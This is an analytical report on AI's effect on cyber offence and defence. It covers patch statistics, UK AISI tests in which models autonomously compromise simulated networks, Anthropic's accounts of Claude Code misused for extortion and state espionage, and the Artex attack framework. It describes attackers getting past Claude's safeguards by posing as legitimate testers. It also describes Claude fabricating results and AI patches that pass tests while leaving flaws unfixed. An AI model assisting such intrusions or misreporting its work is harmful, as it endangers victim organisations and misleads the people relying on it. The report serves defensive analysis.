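The rows aren't a strict sequence, because maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without an outside review. The number of fixes, the last step, is also disputed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had gone to maintainers. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September and couldn't reconcile the totals. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws they received.

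Both numbers make Glasswing look less useful than it is. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. More than half of the 4,866 reports entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers may have had little time to respond. But maintainers, who are often volunteers, are short of labor, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

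AI can also write fixes, but less reliably than the AI Cyber Challenge suggested. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to a flaw without changing how the program worked, and some patches passed the tests while leaving the underlying problem in place. Six difficult flaws can't establish a general success rate, but the results suggest that skilled engineers will still have to check AI-written patches.

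A finished fix can even help attackers at first. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, argue that known vulnerabilities are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days because the fix shows where the flaw was. If the kitchen company installs fixes 40 days after their release, a gang that needs 30 days to build an exploit has 10 days to use it. If AI cuts the gang's work to 2 days, the gang has 38 days. To get back to a 10-day window, the company would have to install fixes within 12 days. A model that helps the software maker write the fix sooner wouldn't shorten the window, because the gang starts work when the fix comes out.

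Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar conclusion with mathematical models in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022). They found that better vulnerability discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit writing helped attackers more than automatic patch writing helped defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either. But according to Tenable, Verizon found that organizations' median time to patch had risen from 32 days the year before, as the number of urgent fixes grew.

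So far, attackers have exploited only a small share of the growing number of new flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities for 2026 by November 13, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI and says attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities.

Garrity calculated that percentage for the first half of 2026 by dividing 495 newly exploited flaws by the number of flaws published in the same six months. Many of the 495 were older, and a flaw published in June may not be attacked until next year, so the percentage doesn't measure the share of new flaws that attackers eventually exploit. A steady percentage of a growing total also means more exploited flaws. If 1.4% held for all 100,222 flaws, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 by mid-November, nearly three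 times the first-half figure. Either exploitation sped up sharply after June or the November reports repeated the earlier ratio.

Other counts differ on whether exploitation is rising as fast as discovery. Cisco's Talos unit found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 flaws covered by Microsoft's October release. But Google reported that exploitation had grown by almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing*). If Google is right, exploitation is roughly keeping pace with discovery, which is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's statement that experts had seen no matching rise.

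The data on speed are also mixed. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Some of that drop may come from the surge in new flaws, which makes the average exploited flaw younger. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, in line with the two previous years.

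The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. If attackers were using AI to find many zero-days, that share would probably have risen, though the data doesn't include undetected attacks. For now, the figures fit faster use of known flaws better than a surge in new zero-days.

Many analysts think that whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the time frame. David Chismon of the NCSC has warned that attackers gain more in the short term, which is compatible with his agency's confidence that defenders have a structural advantage. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more eventually, after a transition that could be difficult. Tuncdogan makes the same argument by citing the hacking tools of the 2000s, which attackers and defenders both adopted until they became standard. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once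 AI has searched the backlog of old code.

The transition will last longest for organizations that can't update their systems. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC advises organizations to install updates automatically where possible, starting with internet-facing systems. The agency also warns that some old technology may no longer be usable if its owners can't secure it. If the maker has stopped issuing fixes, a defender who finds a new flaw can only isolate the machine or replace it.

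## The case for running whole attacks with little human work

Scanners and phishing kits automate single stages of an attack, but a skilled person still has to read the results, decide what to try next and change the plan when something fails. People who hold the third view think that this labor limits how many attacks a group can run, and that AI therefore helps most when it links the stages.

AI can help a gang attack more companies without beating an expert at any single stage. The attack on the hypothetical kitchen company took the gang 100 hours. If AI does 80% of the work, the gang spends 20 hours on each company and can attack five in the time one used to take. If AI does 90%, the gang can attack ten, and at 99% it can attack a hundred. So it matters a great deal whether AI runs nearly all of an attack or only most of it.

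Linking stages is hard because one failure can end the attack. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't retry completes 32 steps in a row only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. In real runs, models can usually retry after a mistake, so they finish more often than these figures suggest. Still, a small improvement in reliability can turn a model that rarely finishes an attack into one that usually does.

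### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

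| Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weak defenses) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger defenses) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
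| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI tracks the rate of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates the longest task, measured in hours of expert work, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer find their limit. The doubling time is only a rough guide to progress on whole attacks, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and each tests skills in isolation.

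AISI expected its next range, Zero Energy, to last longer. It spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy and followed many standard defensive practices. It gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, but no instructions for doing so.

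AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

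Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But all the runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how many other networks it could take over. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, got more mixed results with the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 59% of the time on the company's benchmark for multi-step attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

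The conditions also favored the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which OpenAI keeps on for the public. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around these safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the simulated machines, but no security team watched for alarms or responded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and that the network had no cloud services or real users.

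These tests of whole attacks mostly cover what happens after a break-in, which is the most important limit on using them to compare stages. AISI misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models still had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI considers them to have started as if an attacker already had a foothold. The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access. The tests are strong evidence that AI can now help with lateral movement, where the NCSC's 2024 table gave every type of attacker minimal uplift or none, but they are much weaker evidence about the initial break-in.

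AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling," because a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve them. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency thought it possible, "perhaps likely," that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of recognized security standards. The agency expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time. It did not think the test proved AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

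The NCSC had rated fully automated advanced attacks unlikely through 2027. A test without active defenders makes that forecast look less reliable but doesn't prove it wrong. The agency now says that any organization's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

### Anthropic's reports and their critics

The best-known claims about AI running real attacks come from Anthropic. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, the company described a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Gabbard later described this operation to the Senate. Claude helped decide which data to take and analyzed the victims' finances to suggest ransoms, some above $500,000. Anthropic thought the tool had let one person do the work of a team.

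In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got Claude to help by telling it that the work was legitimate testing for a security firm.

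Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attackers. Without them, outsiders could not check the story or easily connect it to attacks they had seen. Beaumont also pointed out that the attackers used ordinary open-source tools, which existing security products should detect. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else.

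Others suspected Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, another security researcher, dismissed the report as marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its models are powerful and that they need AI to defend themselves. Meta also had an interest, since it published open-weight models.

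Anthropic had already partly answered the objection about tools in its report by arguing that the way AI coordinated ordinary tools was new. This is a fair reply, because the third view is about coordination. Its answer on the missing evidence was weaker. The company said it had notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities, but that gave the public nothing to check. It also corrected an early statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

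Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the 80 to 90% figure. If it counted actions, the share could be high even if people did most of the difficult thinking, because a model can send hundreds of routine requests while a person makes one decision. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the attackers had put a lot of human work into building the system around Claude. But they could reuse the system on later targets, so that work would not limit the number of attacks the way work repeated for each victim does.

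Later evidence makes Anthropic's account of the campaign more believable but doesn't confirm the percentage. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released five months after it detected the campaign, completed only half the steps of The Last Ones on its own. That result fits with an older model doing much of the work but needing regular human help. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November, Google reported the fully automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers. By then the disagreement over whether AI could link the stages of a real attack was mostly over, but nobody outside Anthropic had verified its account of the 2025 campaign.

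### Agentic frameworks in real attacks

The Chinese group had to build its own system, but by late 2026 attackers could download one. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and David Chismon, 2026), which the NCSC published on November 24, described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later.

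*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses were new. The frameworks ran tools that a typical attacker could already get. Compared with a person using those tools, the frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. They also set off many alarms, although the agency warned that future versions might set off fewer.

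The most popular framework was Artex, which a Chinese security engineer released in the summer of 2026 for authorized testing. The FBI said in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on November 13, that various attackers had used it since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

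The FBI also connected Artex to a break-in affecting customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company. The FBI's alert says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 downstream customers' systems. The version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, a much smaller claim.

Attackers mostly ran Artex on cheap Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, rather than on the most capable models. This supports the third view because it suggests that automation can be useful without the best hacking skill at every stage. But the frameworks succeeded by quickly finding and exploiting old weaknesses, so the attacks also support the second view. Phishing played little part in the NCSC's account.

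The clearest evidence on labor comes from Amazon's investigation, described in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026). Amazon found that Artex let smaller groups run several intrusions at once, on a scale they could not manage before. One operation stole credentials for AI services and used them to run the AI that searched for more credentials.

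Nobody has published a count of these attacks. Martin reported in September that attacks had not yet risen in step with the record number of software fixes, so the rise the NCSC saw was recent. Some of that rise may come from established attackers switching to new tools, which would increase AI-assisted attacks more than the total.

The number of Artex installations is an equally poor substitute, because some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Researchers found more than 1,600 control panels exposed to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 over a longer period, from June to late November, with 90% first seen after the developer had withdrawn the software.

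In its December 5 announcement, the FBI treated Artex as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup. An attacker with a long list of poorly protected organizations may not mind that work, since supervising several attacks takes much less labor than carrying them out.

### Novices and experts

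A controlled trial could show whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Researchers would give people of different skill levels the same hacking tasks, let half of them use AI, and compare the results. Such trials are rare, and AISI's December tests did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), one of the few relevant studies, gave hacking challenges to 62 employees, half of them security experts. The participants worked first with only the internet and then with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Novices got somewhat further with the model and experts didn't, but neither group showed a statistically significant gain. Practice from the first round could explain some of the novices' improvement. The study is also a poor guide to attacks in 2026, because the model could not run an attack by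 itself.

Criminal cases show that novices can now do things they couldn't before. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built its technical parts without Claude. The FBI says the Artex framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. But that describes what Artex makes possible, and the FBI doesn't report how many of the attackers were beginners.

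*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published by Amazon's CJ Moses in February 2026, describes a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. AI gave the attacker the reach of a larger group, but not an expert's ability to get past good defenses. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and usually gave up on better-protected networks and found easier ones.

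Experts can get more from the same model because they know what to ask and can tell when it is wrong. Sean Heelan needed his own knowledge to separate o3's real discoveries from its many false alarms, and the Chinese group had to recognize the passwords that Claude had made up. A beginner might have wasted days on either. This advantage shrinks as models get better at checking their own work. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic engineers with no security training a working exploit.

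Which attackers gain most from AI also depends on how the gain is measured. If AI takes a beginner from no successful attacks a year to five, and a skilled group from ten to a hundred, the beginner has gained a new ability but the group has added far more victims. The evidence from 2026 fits this pattern reasonably well, though it lacks good numbers for either kind of gain. Novices have probably gained the most relative to their starting point, while small groups with some skill seem to have gained the most in the number of attacks they can run.

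Safeguards probably hold novices back more than experts. The group in Anthropic's November 2025 report got around Claude's safeguards, and skilled attackers can do some of the work themselves if a model refuses. A beginner may have to wait for an open-weight model with similar ability and weaker safeguards. KBY Technologies reports that AISI puts open-weight models four to six months behind the best closed ones.

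Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. With a lag of that length, open-weight models would have reached similar ability between August and October, around the time AI-assisted attacks rose. Artex also came out that summer, so we can't tell from the timing whether it or the more capable models contributed more to the rise. If the same lag applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, open-weight models would catch up with it between about March and May 2027. The NCSC expects them to reach comparable ability sometime in 2027.
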